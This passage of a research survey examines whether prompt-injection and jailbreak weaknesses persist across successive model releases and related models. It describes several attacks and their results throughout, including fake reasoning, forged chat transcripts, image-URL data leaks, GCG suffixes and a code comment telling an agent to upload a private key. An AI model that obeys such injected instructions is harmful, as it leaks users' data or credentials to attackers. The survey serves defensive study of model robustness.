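Other tricks may have replaced it. Wallace and colleagues show a random selection of GPT-Red's successful attacks on older models. Two attacks on GPT-5.1 imitate the model's reasoning, while one on GPT-5.5 poses as a routine message about a missing step in a software project. The selection has only eight examples, so it is at most weak evidence that the kinds of attack that succeed changed as the models did.

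### Old attacks on new models, and the reverse

Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT models that it hadn't trained against, including earlier ones up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. Attacks developed on newer versions are therefore a concern for anyone still running an old version. However, the result also fits the general order of robustness seen in the competitions. The replay included only GPT models, so it can't separate this explanation from a family effect.

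Transfer was less consistent in an earlier experiment. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks that worked on each one against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, and the researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to target each model's particular weaknesses. If all nine defenders were OpenAI models, as seems likely, even closely related models can be vulnerable to different attack strings. But the design also made transfer less likely, because the attacker was rewarded for beating one defender at a time, not for finding attacks that would work on the others.

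When OpenAI reran the human attacks from the Arena on GPT-5.6, all of them failed; the one recorded success was a grading error. New attacks that GPT-Red developed against GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios did succeed, though less than 4% of the time. A tester who only replayed the human attacks would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.6 was immune in these scenarios.

GPT-Red's attacks are much stronger than those in most archives. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the Arena's scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The 84% is a share of scenarios, while the rate below 4% is an average over attempts, so comparing them doesn't show how much the model improved. Neither test included the protections that OpenAI's products have around the model.

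Even the rate below 4% may understate GPT-5.6's vulnerability, because the model had trained on attacks by the same attacker. In a harder test, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on sets of tasks withheld from training, including everything that involved coding agents. The attacks' success rate across these tests ranged from 11% to nearly 50%.

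By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same difference in the results that OpenAI added to the model's system card, the safety report released with it. For an assistant like Dana's, which reads strangers' emails, the figures for attacks through tools matter more than those for direct injections.

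### The same test on successive versions

Developers often change their tests between system cards, so the next table compares two versions only where a single source tested both in the same way. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (later that year). All the Claude figures are for models that reasoned before answering and ran without Anthropic's safeguards designed specifically against injection.

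Several rows involve Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the newest ones. For the computer-use tests, in which the model operates a graphical interface, Shade optimizes its attacks directly on 14 test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The rates are calculated over all attempts.

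| Source and date | Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, May 2025 | Average of the six adaptive tests | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 89.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 42.1% |
| Wallace and colleagues, July 2026 | Fake reasoning | GPT-5.1: 94.8% | GPT-5.6: 4.1% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Shade, coding | Opus 4.8: 7.03% | Opus 5: 0.56% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Shade, computer use | Opus 4.8: 7.14% | Opus 5: 0.54% |
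| Anthropic, July 2026 | Browser attacks | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.70% |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Fable 5: 6.5% | Fable 5.1: 1.0% |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Shade, coding | Fable 5: 9.70% | Fable 5.1: 9.26% |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Stronger Shade, coding | Fable 5: 86.87% | Fable 5.1: 56.87% |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Shade, computer use | Fable 5: 2.50% | Fable 5.1: 0.07% |
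| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Browser attacks | Fable 5: 6.04% | Fable 5.1: 2.64% |

In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, each release from GPT-5.3 onward was more robust than the last, but on the newer Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5. The most likely explanation is that the final round of training fixed weaknesses that GPT-Red had found but left many that Gray Swan's human participants found. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack from the 2025 Arena, yet a single attempt with one of the newer attacks succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's training apparently generalized to the 2025 human attacks much better than to the newer ones.

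Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every test, but Claude models of about the same age differed in robustness. Mythos 5 had the best result of any model on Gray Swan's benchmark at its release, according to Anthropic's card for that model. In the July tests, attacks on it succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding and 0.82% of the time in computer use, close to the rates for Opus 5. But browser attacks succeeded against it 29.7% of the time, almost as often as against Opus 4.8, and only 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Customers therefore can't assume that a new Claude model that resists injection in one setting will resist it in another.

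The table can't include older Claude models because the benchmarks have changed. The published rates for Opus 4.5 come from Gray Swan's retired benchmark, and Anthropic relied partly on a new one when it judged Sonnet 5 more robust than Sonnet 4.6. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. The 7.03% for Opus 4.8 may not mean that robustness has declined sharply since then, because the attacker or the scenarios may have changed.

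### When the old model answers for the new one

Some of the results for Fable 5.1 come mostly from a different model. Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, that detect requests related to hacking or biology. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead, which is Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. Injections in coding tasks often trigger the hacking filter.

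Among requests that received a valid response in the first Shade coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. The two similar attack success rates, 9.26% and 9.70%, therefore mostly reflect Opus 4.8's behavior. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

The split was even clearer with the stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The other requests, about 64% of the total, went to Opus 4.8, and since the overall success rate was 56.87%, attacks must have succeeded in nearly nine in ten of them. The filter didn't choose requests at random, so the ones that reached Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks. Even so, a customer who upgraded to Fable 5.1 for coding would still have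 been exposed to the weaknesses of Opus 4.8. A release that passes requests to its predecessor shares its vulnerabilities directly, even if the two models have no training in common.

These handovers also distort comparisons between cards. Opus 5's rate in the first Shade coding test was 0.56% in July and 2.68% in the later card, but Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in the later test. Gray Swan also found that earlier Claude 5 runs labeled as having no reasoning had used it.

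A low score against the weaker version of Shade does not show that a model will resist the stronger one. Opus 5's rate on the same 40 scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against the stronger version. Opus 4.8 was probably responsible for some of this rise, although the attacker also beat Opus 5 directly. Sonnet 5 is a clearer case because it answered every request itself in the first test, and its rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically well prepared because it practices on the test scenarios, but the weaker one does too, so the difference comes from the attacker's training.

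Anthropic's additional safeguards, which include probes that check tool results for injections before the model acts on them, can reverse the ranking. Sonnet 5 was much more robust than Fable 5.1 without the probes, but turning them on reduced the stronger Shade's success rate to 15.76% against Sonnet 5 and 12.80% against Fable 5.1.

The browser test in the Fable 5.1 card comes closest to following attacks from one Claude release to the next. Anthropic generated the attacks on Opus 4.7 and then ran them on later models, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Of the 29 successes recorded for Fable 5.1, 20 were against Opus 4.8 and one was against Opus 5, both of which had taken over from it. The published shares of requests that each model answered allow a rough estimate of their separate rates:

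| Model that answered | Approximate attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 121 | 20 | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 55 | 1 | 2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 924 | 8 | 0.9% |

Attacks made on Opus 4.7 thus seem to have worked fairly often on its immediate successor and rarely on the models after that. This could mean that inherited weaknesses fade over several releases, or that the later models are better at resisting attacks in general. The numbers are small, and the classifiers again decided which model saw which attack. Anthropic also doesn't give the success rate on Opus 4.7 itself, which would be the upper limit for transfer.

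### The missing outside models

Developers rarely run their attacks on anyone else's models, though Anthropic's use of the Gray Swan benchmark is an exception. In the later card, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and 24% to 53% of the time against most of the others. But these overall success rates don't show whether two Claude models were vulnerable to the same attacks. The conditions also differed, since Gray Swan tested the Claude models with the blocking classifiers on and the other models through their public services, which may or may not have had safeguards.

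Even this comparison is poorly suited to following a family over time, because Anthropic now leaves out models that participants attacked in the competitions behind the benchmark. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes some of the family's older versions.

OpenAI could run a more informative test by replaying its saved fake-reasoning attacks on another developer's model that is about as robust as GPT-5.1. If they worked equally well there, that would be evidence against a weakness specific to the GPT family. Nobody outside the company can do this properly, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and publishes only examples of its attacks. Google also publishes only examples, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 describes its test set only as "known prompt injection attacks".

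Grading errors are also harder to find from outside, because someone with only the scores can't tell them from real regressions. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a jailbreak test in the same card. OpenAI traced some of the apparent failures to the automated grader, but the rest seemed to be a real regression in how the model handled requests for help with illegal activity.

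## Outside tests of several releases, and attacks that outlived an update

Outside researchers can run the same test on many developers' models, which developers rarely do. But the researchers usually access the models through public services and don't know what changed between releases. In their tests, many new versions do better than the ones they replaced, but some do much worse.

### Versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen over time

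In *Robustness Over Time* (2026), Liu, Cong and colleagues compared dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with successive generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They first posted the study in 2023 and later extended it to newer models. They measured misclassification, jailbreaks and hallucination, but not prompt injection.

In the misclassification test, models labeled sentences as, for example, positive or negative after the sentences or the instructions had been slightly altered. The altered texts came from existing collections and stayed the same for every version, so this test resembles a replay. The jailbreak test was adaptive because three automated methods, including TAP, rewrote their prompts in response to each model's replies. In the hallucination test, models chose between a correct answer and a made-up one.

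Updates did not consistently improve robustness, and the best version often depended on the test. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it. With altered instructions, however, it labeled only 4% of the sentences in one set correctly, compared with 56% and 43% for the other two versions. This was partly because the snapshot often did not use the required answer format, and it scored only 19% even without any alterations. The newest GPT-4o snapshot also resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors but was no better at labeling. Among the smallest Llama models, the instruction-trained Llama 3 did better than the Llama 2 chat model against two jailbreak methods and worse against the third.

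To look for a cause, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model then refused more jailbreaks but became less accurate on three of the labeling tasks. Training against one weakness can evidently make another worse, so a better jailbreak score is a poor reason to skip testing a new release for injection. The study does not show how injection vulnerabilities carry over between versions.

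Liu and colleagues also repeated the labeling tests every week in early 2024, using the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" instead of a dated snapshot. The results shifted in mid-February, when OpenAI pointed that name at a newer snapshot. Customers using the general name began using the newer model without changing their software.

### Injection tests on successive releases

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested injection directly. They gave 19 models 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and organizing files, and hid 56 kinds of attack in the material the models would read. One attack was a request, placed in a code comment, to upload a private key. All the models used the same simple harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, which lets a model run one terminal command at a time.

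GPT-4o-mini judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. Software also checked for signs that the attack had succeeded, such as altered credentials. The table gives the share of attack runs that succeeded by each measure, for the first model and then the second.

| First model | Second model | How the second differs | Judge | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Newer | 26.3% → 12.6% | 25.8% → 19.6% |
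| GPT-5 | GPT-5-Nano | Smaller | 26.3% → 8.4% | 25.8% → 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Newer | 16.8% → 33.8% | 7.5% → 27.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Newer | 18.5% → 8.4% | 9.8% → 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Newer | 23.2% → 20.2% | 18.5% → 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Newer | 17.6% → 41.9% | 15.3% → 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-4B | Newer and smaller | 20.9% → 10.4% | 14.6% → 6.9% |
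| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Larger | 20.9% → 25.7% | 14.6% → 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Larger | 29.9% → 22.0% | 16.2% → 13.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Larger | 18.7% → 13.8% | 11.8% → 9.8% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are the fairest pair of successive versions to compare. Each had 1,599 attack runs and completed 92.5% of the tasks when there was no attack, so GPT-5.4's lower attack success rate is unlikely to come from being less able to do the tasks. The size of the improvement is less certain, since the success rate fell by about half by the judge's count but only a quarter by the software's. The judge missed 24 of 60 successful attacks in a sample that people also labeled, while the software sometimes counts an action that the agent would have taken anyway.

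These rates don't show whether GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to the same injections as GPT-5. If both models faced the same 1,599 combinations of task and attack, then by the judge's count about 421 attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 201 against GPT-5.4. The transfer rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 could be anything from 0% to 48%. By chance alone, about 53 attacks would have succeeded against both models, a transfer rate of 12.6%. Nguyen and colleagues recorded every run by model, task and attack, so researchers could calculate the actual overlap from their data and compare it with the overlap for an unrelated model.

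Two of the newer models were much more vulnerable than the older ones, probably in part because they were more capable. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5%. The older Flash-Lite model completed 67.5% and the newer one 92.5%. An agent that gets stuck early may never read the injected text, or may try to obey it and fail. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.5, though longer runs by the same model were no riskier than shorter ones. Even if greater capability explains part of the difference, these two newer models are still riskier for customers to use with untrusted files.

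Some of the other comparisons are too weak to support a conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash had only 94 attack runs, so its rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. In a separate set of runs using 20 of the attacks, the rate was 53.0%. The table omits Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose 3.2% rate resulted from a spending limit that cut its runs short. The models also weren't all tested on the same combinations of task and attack, which matters because average success rates for individual tasks ranged from 4.6% to 51.6%.

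Larger models were more robust in the Llama and Gemma pairs but less robust in the Qwen2.5 pair. Training against injection made a clearer difference than size. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign, a pair of Llama models with this extra training. Injections had a success rate of 11.5% against the smaller model, compared with 25.8% against the Llama model it was built on. For the larger model, the rates were 7.8% and 29.6%. Models that share nearly all of their development can therefore still differ greatly in how often injections succeed.

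PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers newer models. PromptArmor is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. It took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The table shows the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded, with PromptArmor's 95% margins of error in percentage points.

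| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% (±4.0) | Grok 4.7: 33.3% (±6.7) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% (±6.7) | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% (±6.9) | Muse Wonder: 15.2% (±5.1) |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 22.4% (±5.9) | Gemini 4 Argon: 4.3% (±2.9) |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling: 39.0% (±6.9) | Inkling 2 Small: 30.0% (±6.5) |
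| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% (±6.8) | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% (±6.5) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% (±6.9) | GLM-5.3: 37.1% (±6.8) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% (±6.6) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% (±7.1) |

Four of the newer models were clearly more robust, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was clearly less so. The other three differences could be noise. Claude Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2, which the table omits, both had a rate of 10.0%. Some pairs, including the Google and Thinking Machines ones, may differ in size as well as version. If PromptArmor refined its attacks on only some of these models, the rates for those models would be too high compared with the others.

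Even so, the results fit poorly with the idea that a family keeps roughly the same level of robustness. Dziemian's claim that family predicts robustness better than capability does came from comparing models at a single time, and many of the models in the same family were different sizes from one generation. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded at the same rate against Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 58 points below the rate against Grok 4.5. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is also striking because the 2025 Arena attacks had all failed against GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's tests.

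### Similar profiles don't mean the same attacks work

Comparing success rates by type of attack is more informative than comparing overall rates. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured these rates for 12 models, though for jailbreaks instead of injections. They used five styles of conversation, such as telling a personal story or imagining a hypothetical scenario, to pursue 300 harmful goals in ten categories. The attack success rates for each combination of style and category make up a model's vulnerability profile.

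They report that the profiles of the GPT models correlated at about 0.9 for most combinations, and that the Gemini profiles were nearly identical across versions. They conclude that models in a family inherit similar vulnerabilities, but the GPT figure comes from only two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The two sizes of Llama 2 were also similar, while Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than either.

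Whether a model family looks consistent depends on the measure. The hypothetical scenario was the most effective attack style against both Llama 2 models and the newer 8B model, though it succeeded more often against the newer one. The most effective style was different for each of the three Gemini models. Attack styles can keep the same relative effectiveness even as a model becomes more vulnerable overall, and two models' success rates across styles can correlate strongly even if the most effective style differs.

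The larger problem is that a profile contains only rates. Suppose a tester tries 30 attacks in each of three categories, and 15, 9 and 3 of them succeed against version 1. If the same numbers succeed against version 2, the two profiles have a correlation of 1. Yet the 15 attacks that succeed against version 2 in the first category could be the 15 that failed against version 1, and the successful attacks in the other two categories could also all be different. The transfer rate would then be zero.

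In this study, a separate model wrote each conversation and adapted it to the target's replies, rather than replaying a fixed set of attacks. Attacks with the same style and goal could therefore succeed on two models using quite different text, so the profiles are evidence about classes of attack rather than specific wordings.

The correlations need a comparison with unrelated models, even as evidence about classes. Most developers train their models to refuse help with violence more firmly than help with a misleading article, which would give nearly any two profiles a similar shape. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* compared how hard it was to get models to comply with each forbidden request and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models, so 0.9 within a family may be only a modest increase.

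Nihal and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to resist attacks that used particular conversation styles. The attack success rate fell 15 to 32 percentage points more for those styles than for styles left out of the training. A developer that trains a new version against one class of attack may therefore leave the model's other weaknesses largely in place.

*REPRO* informally reports that jailbreaks carried over between Grok versions, but its other results suggest that this may not be specific to Grok. REPRO's software saves successful attacks, which can supply up to 8 of the first 24 prompts it tries on a new request. This first batch contained a successful attack for at least half of the requests tested on a fast version of Grok 4.1, but also for at least half of those tested on Google's Gemma 2 9B and, on one benchmark, on GPT-4o-mini. The Grok successes are also harder to verify,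 since three judge models all agreed on only 61% of the 33 Grok 4.1 replies they labeled.

### A forged transcript, two and a half years later

Individual users sometimes retry an old trick on a new model. In March 2023 the programmer Thomas (2025) asked ChatGPT to think of a number between one and five. He then sent a single message that contained a guess and invented the rest of the game, including the chatbot's replies and a second, correct guess. It ended by asking whether he had won. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 said he had.

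On November 12, 2025, Thomas sent exactly the same text to ChatGPT, which by then used GPT-5, and it worked again. It also worked on Claude.

The fault here lies mainly with the models. The entire text was inside one user message, and its invented turns had plain labels instead of the special tokens that separate real messages, so the chat software would have had no reserved tokens to strip out. Thomas thinks models have become so good at recognizing conversations in any format that they accept a fake transcript as part of the real conversation, and that their helpfulness training makes them go along with it.

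The trick also worked on Claude, which is evidence that the weakness isn't specific to the GPT family. Thomas tested only versions from the start and end of a long period, so his post doesn't show whether the trick worked on every version in between.

It is also a very mild attack, with no operator's rule to break. The model may have had no fixed number in mind, and could have been playing along when it agreed that the user won. When Thomas used the same trick in the GPT-3.5 days to seek terrible legal advice, ChatGPT soon refused. The harmless version survived, but that doesn't show that a dangerous one did. Forged turns can do real harm, though. In Russinovich's replays of attacks on an email assistant, fake turns and forged tool calls accounted for most of the successful attacks on two unrelated models.

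### When the harness is at fault

An attack can also survive an update because the software around the model hasn't changed. In one well-known data leak, an injection gets a chatbot to put an image in its reply, with private text from the conversation hidden in the image's web address. The chat window loads the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker's server.

Embrace The Red's *37C3 New Important Instructions*, a set of slides from a security researcher's talk, lists the status of this leak in seven products as of November 2023. The leak was fixed in six, including Bing Chat, Claude, Google Bard and Discord, and was marked "won't fix" for ChatGPT. The products used models from several developers, but they had all displayed images in a way that let data leak.

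A company can close this leak by blocking images from unknown addresses, without retraining the model. If it replaces the model but leaves the chat window unchanged, the leak will still work whenever the new model follows the injected instruction. The model has to write the attacker's address, and the window has to load the image from it. Someone who saw private data escape from both versions could easily blame a weakness inherited by the new model and overlook the unchanged window.

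Some exploits work without the model obeying the attacker. In August 2026 Willison described an exploit against Claude Code as a "confused environment attack" because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website involved.

The harness also affects whether the model obeys injected instructions. On a set of tasks where attacks often worked, Nguyen and colleagues added instructions telling the model to follow only the user's request, with a reminder after every tool result. The average success rate of attacks on five models fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it fell by 68.6 points, far more than the 24-point difference between this model and its predecessor in the main test. Those two figures come from different sets of attacks, but a customer who rewrites the system message while upgrading the model can't credit the model alone when an old attack stops working.

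Nguyen and colleagues came closest to separating the two causes by changing only the harness and keeping the model, task and attack the same. They took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent and replayed them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) succeeded again. The share was 28.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and 16.0% for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. An operator who collected attacks in one harness may thus learn little from them about the same model in another.

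The real effect of changing the harness is probably smaller than this drop. The experiment did not rerun the attacks in the original harness, so it is unclear how many would have succeeded again there. The judge had probably also misclassified some of the original successes, since it reached the same verdict only 90.2% of the time when it rescored the same runs. GPT-4o-mini, which accounted for more than half of the replays, completed only 20.5% of its assigned tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% under attack in the main test, so it may often have failed before it could do what the attacker wanted.

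## Why related models share weaknesses

Two related models can be vulnerable to the same attack because one inherited a weakness from the other, or because nearly every language model has that weakness. At least five explanations are plausible, and they predict different patterns of shared vulnerability across models.

| Explanation | Models that should fall to the same attacks |
|---|---|
| Inherited weights and tokenizer | Models built on one pretrained model, whoever fine-tuned them |
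| Reused post-training data and methods | Models from one developer, even with separate pretraining |
| Common role markers and conversation format | Models with the same chat template, mainly for attacks that imitate or depend on it |
| Training on a predecessor's outputs | A student and its teacher, even from different developers |
| A weakness of all current language models | All models, though robust ones less often |

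Several of these explanations can be true at once. Most of the evidence concerns jailbreaks or harmless test behaviors, so it bears on prompt injection only indirectly.

### Attack strings that reveal ancestry

The best evidence for inherited weights as a cause comes from research on detecting copied models. A company that releases a model may want to know whether someone else's product is a modified version of it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) test for this with attack strings in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. They write a prompt asking the original model to output a random word, then add a suffix to the prompt and use GCG to adjust it until the model slightly prefers one chosen word over another. They do this for about 300 pairs of words, then give the same prompts to the suspect model and count how many preferences match. If clearly more match than in unrelated models, the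 suspect is probably a descendant.

Hu and colleagues tested this method on 693 modified versions of five open-weight models. Of these, 463 had further training and 230 stored their weights less precisely to save memory. The method recognized 81% to 98% of descendants, depending on the original model and how much of the output the tester could see, and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. The descendants it missed had usually lost much of their general ability, which suggests that their makers had changed them heavily.

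This is evidence of a shared weakness because each prompt is a small injection fitted to one model. If the prompts worked only because they were strong attacks, they would work on unrelated models too. The tokenizer doesn't seem to be the main cause. Hu and colleagues repeated the test for Llama 3 and Mistral using only words that are single tokens in both tokenizers, and the method still worked.

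However, the recognition rate doesn't measure how often individual prompts transfer. An unrelated model might match about half of the preferences by chance, so a descendant could be recognizable even if many prompts no longer worked on it. The injected task is also harmless, so safety training doesn't discourage it.

In *RAFP*, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) made ten "fingerprints" for each of four original models. Each fingerprint is a gibberish prompt that makes a model produce one specific reply. After fine-tuning, 93% to 100% still worked. On nine public models built on Llama 2 7B, 20% to 100% worked, but none worked on five unrelated models.

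These strings probably exaggerate how well an ordinary attack would persist, because Tsai and colleagues optimized them on fine-tuned versions as well as the original. Standard GCG strings are a fairer test because they are optimized on the original alone. They worked 25% to 80% of the time on the original models and 23% to 63% on the fine-tuned versions. They kept 75% to 93% of their success rate, which is close to the maximum for transfer.

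Tsai and colleagues explain this persistence by how rare the prompts are. For one small step of fine-tuning:

change in log-probability of the reply ≈ learning rate × average gradient alignment

An example's gradient is the direction in which training would move the weights to make its reply more likely. Alignment measures how much the fine-tuning examples push the weights in the same direction as the fingerprint. Fine-tuning data contains almost no gibberish, and ordinary examples push the weights in directions mostly unrelated to the fingerprint's, so the average alignment stays near zero.

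The proof covers only one training step and assumes that the effects of ordinary examples roughly cancel out, so long training could still erase a fingerprint. The same reasoning suggests that readable injections are less durable, because they resemble ordinary instructions and developers train against them directly.

### Same weights or same family?

Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on several open-weight chat models and found that the strings that worked best on a fine-tuned model were those made on its own parent. One comparison helps separate the effect of shared weights from that of a shared family. They made a set of strings on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, another model fine-tuned from the same base, and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each of eight models. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which the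 strings worked, alongside the rate for strings made directly on the targets.

| Parent of the targets | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Strings from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | Strings made on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Same model | 40.2% | 47.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | Larger sibling | 0.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Next generation | 1.4% | 34.8% |
| Baichuan2 7B | Unrelated | 21.8% | 70.2% |
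| DeepSeek 7B | Unrelated | 19.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 7B | Unrelated | 9.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 7B | Unrelated | 9.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unrelated | 2.8% | 59.0% |

Llama 2 13B has the same developer and tokenizer as Llama 2 7B, yet the strings almost never worked on its descendants. They worked more often on the descendants of every unrelated model. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 are harder to attack in general, but strings made directly on their descendants still succeeded about a third of the time. Sharing the same weights mattered a great deal for these strings, while being in the same family didn't help at all. Two other collections of harmful requests showed the same pattern.

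Tan and colleagues could also use only the parent model's internal representations to predict which jailbreaks would survive fine-tuning. These representations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model processes text. A simple classifier that used them from Llama 2 7B was right about 75% of the time for fine-tuned versions it hadn't encountered. The parent's representations evidently contain something that fine-tuning preserves.

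### Similar representations without shared weights

Models can also develop similar representations without having any weights in common. Angell and colleagues measured this with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest representations in one model, did the same in a second model, and compared the resulting pairs of neighbors:

similarity = neighbor pairs found in both models ÷ neighbor pairs found in either model

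Among 20 open-weight models, no pair with highly similar representations had weak jailbreak transfer, and the correlation between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But jailbreaks transferred well between some models with low similarity. The correlation isn't enough to determine the cause, since shared weights, shared training data or general capability could all make representations more alike.

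Angell and colleagues tested whether making models more similar increased the transfer of jailbreaks between them. They trained a student model from one family on a teacher model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, with the teacher drawn from another family. They also included the student's own refusals in the training data to preserve its safety training. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, even though the teacher had supplied no harmful replies.

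This is good evidence that training on another model's outputs can create a shared weakness to jailbreaks. However, the attacks transferred from student to teacher, and a customer who upgrades needs to know whether they transfer the other way, from the old model (the teacher) to the new one.

Distillation might also explain why GCG strings transferred between sizes of Qwen3 but not between sizes of Llama 2. Alibaba says it trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The strings in that injection experiment came from Qwen3-4B, so the transfer may have been from a student model to its teachers.

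### Hidden traits in a teacher's outputs

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when they have no visible connection to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They deleted any output that contained something other than numbers, then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student sometimes became much more likely to name cats when asked for its favorite animal.

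Cloud and colleagues saw traits such as a preference for cats pass from teacher to student only when both models started from the same or closely matched weights. If vulnerability to injection spread the same way, a developer could pass it on through data that looked clean, but only to a model with the same pretrained starting point.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original ones fixed, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system message. After one round of training, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system message matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system message, compared with 8.9% before training.

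A later study, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), still finds hidden transmission, including cases in which training on outputs from a teacher with one trait strengthens a different trait in the student. The phenomenon is not settled. But a preference for an animal is very different from a tendency to obey instructions in emails, and the effect may not occur at all if a developer trains all of a new model's weights.

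### The same gaps in post-training

A developer can also recreate a weakness by reusing training material for each new model. If two models learn to resist the same collection of attacks, both may remain vulnerable to attacks missing from it. If this explanation is right, models from one developer should share weaknesses to classes of attack, and a weakness should last until the developer trains against it. The history of fake reasoning in the GPT-5 series fits this prediction.

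Ye and colleagues offer a reason to expect such gaps. A model might resist an injected command because it recognizes that the text came from a tool, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. In the second case, an unfamiliar attack could get through. In one of their tests, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to upload a file of passwords. The plain command succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% on every other model. With fake reasoning added, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time on all of them.

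That looks like a gap in training that several models share. But Ye and colleagues attacked only OpenAI's models, so models from every developer could just as well have the same gap.

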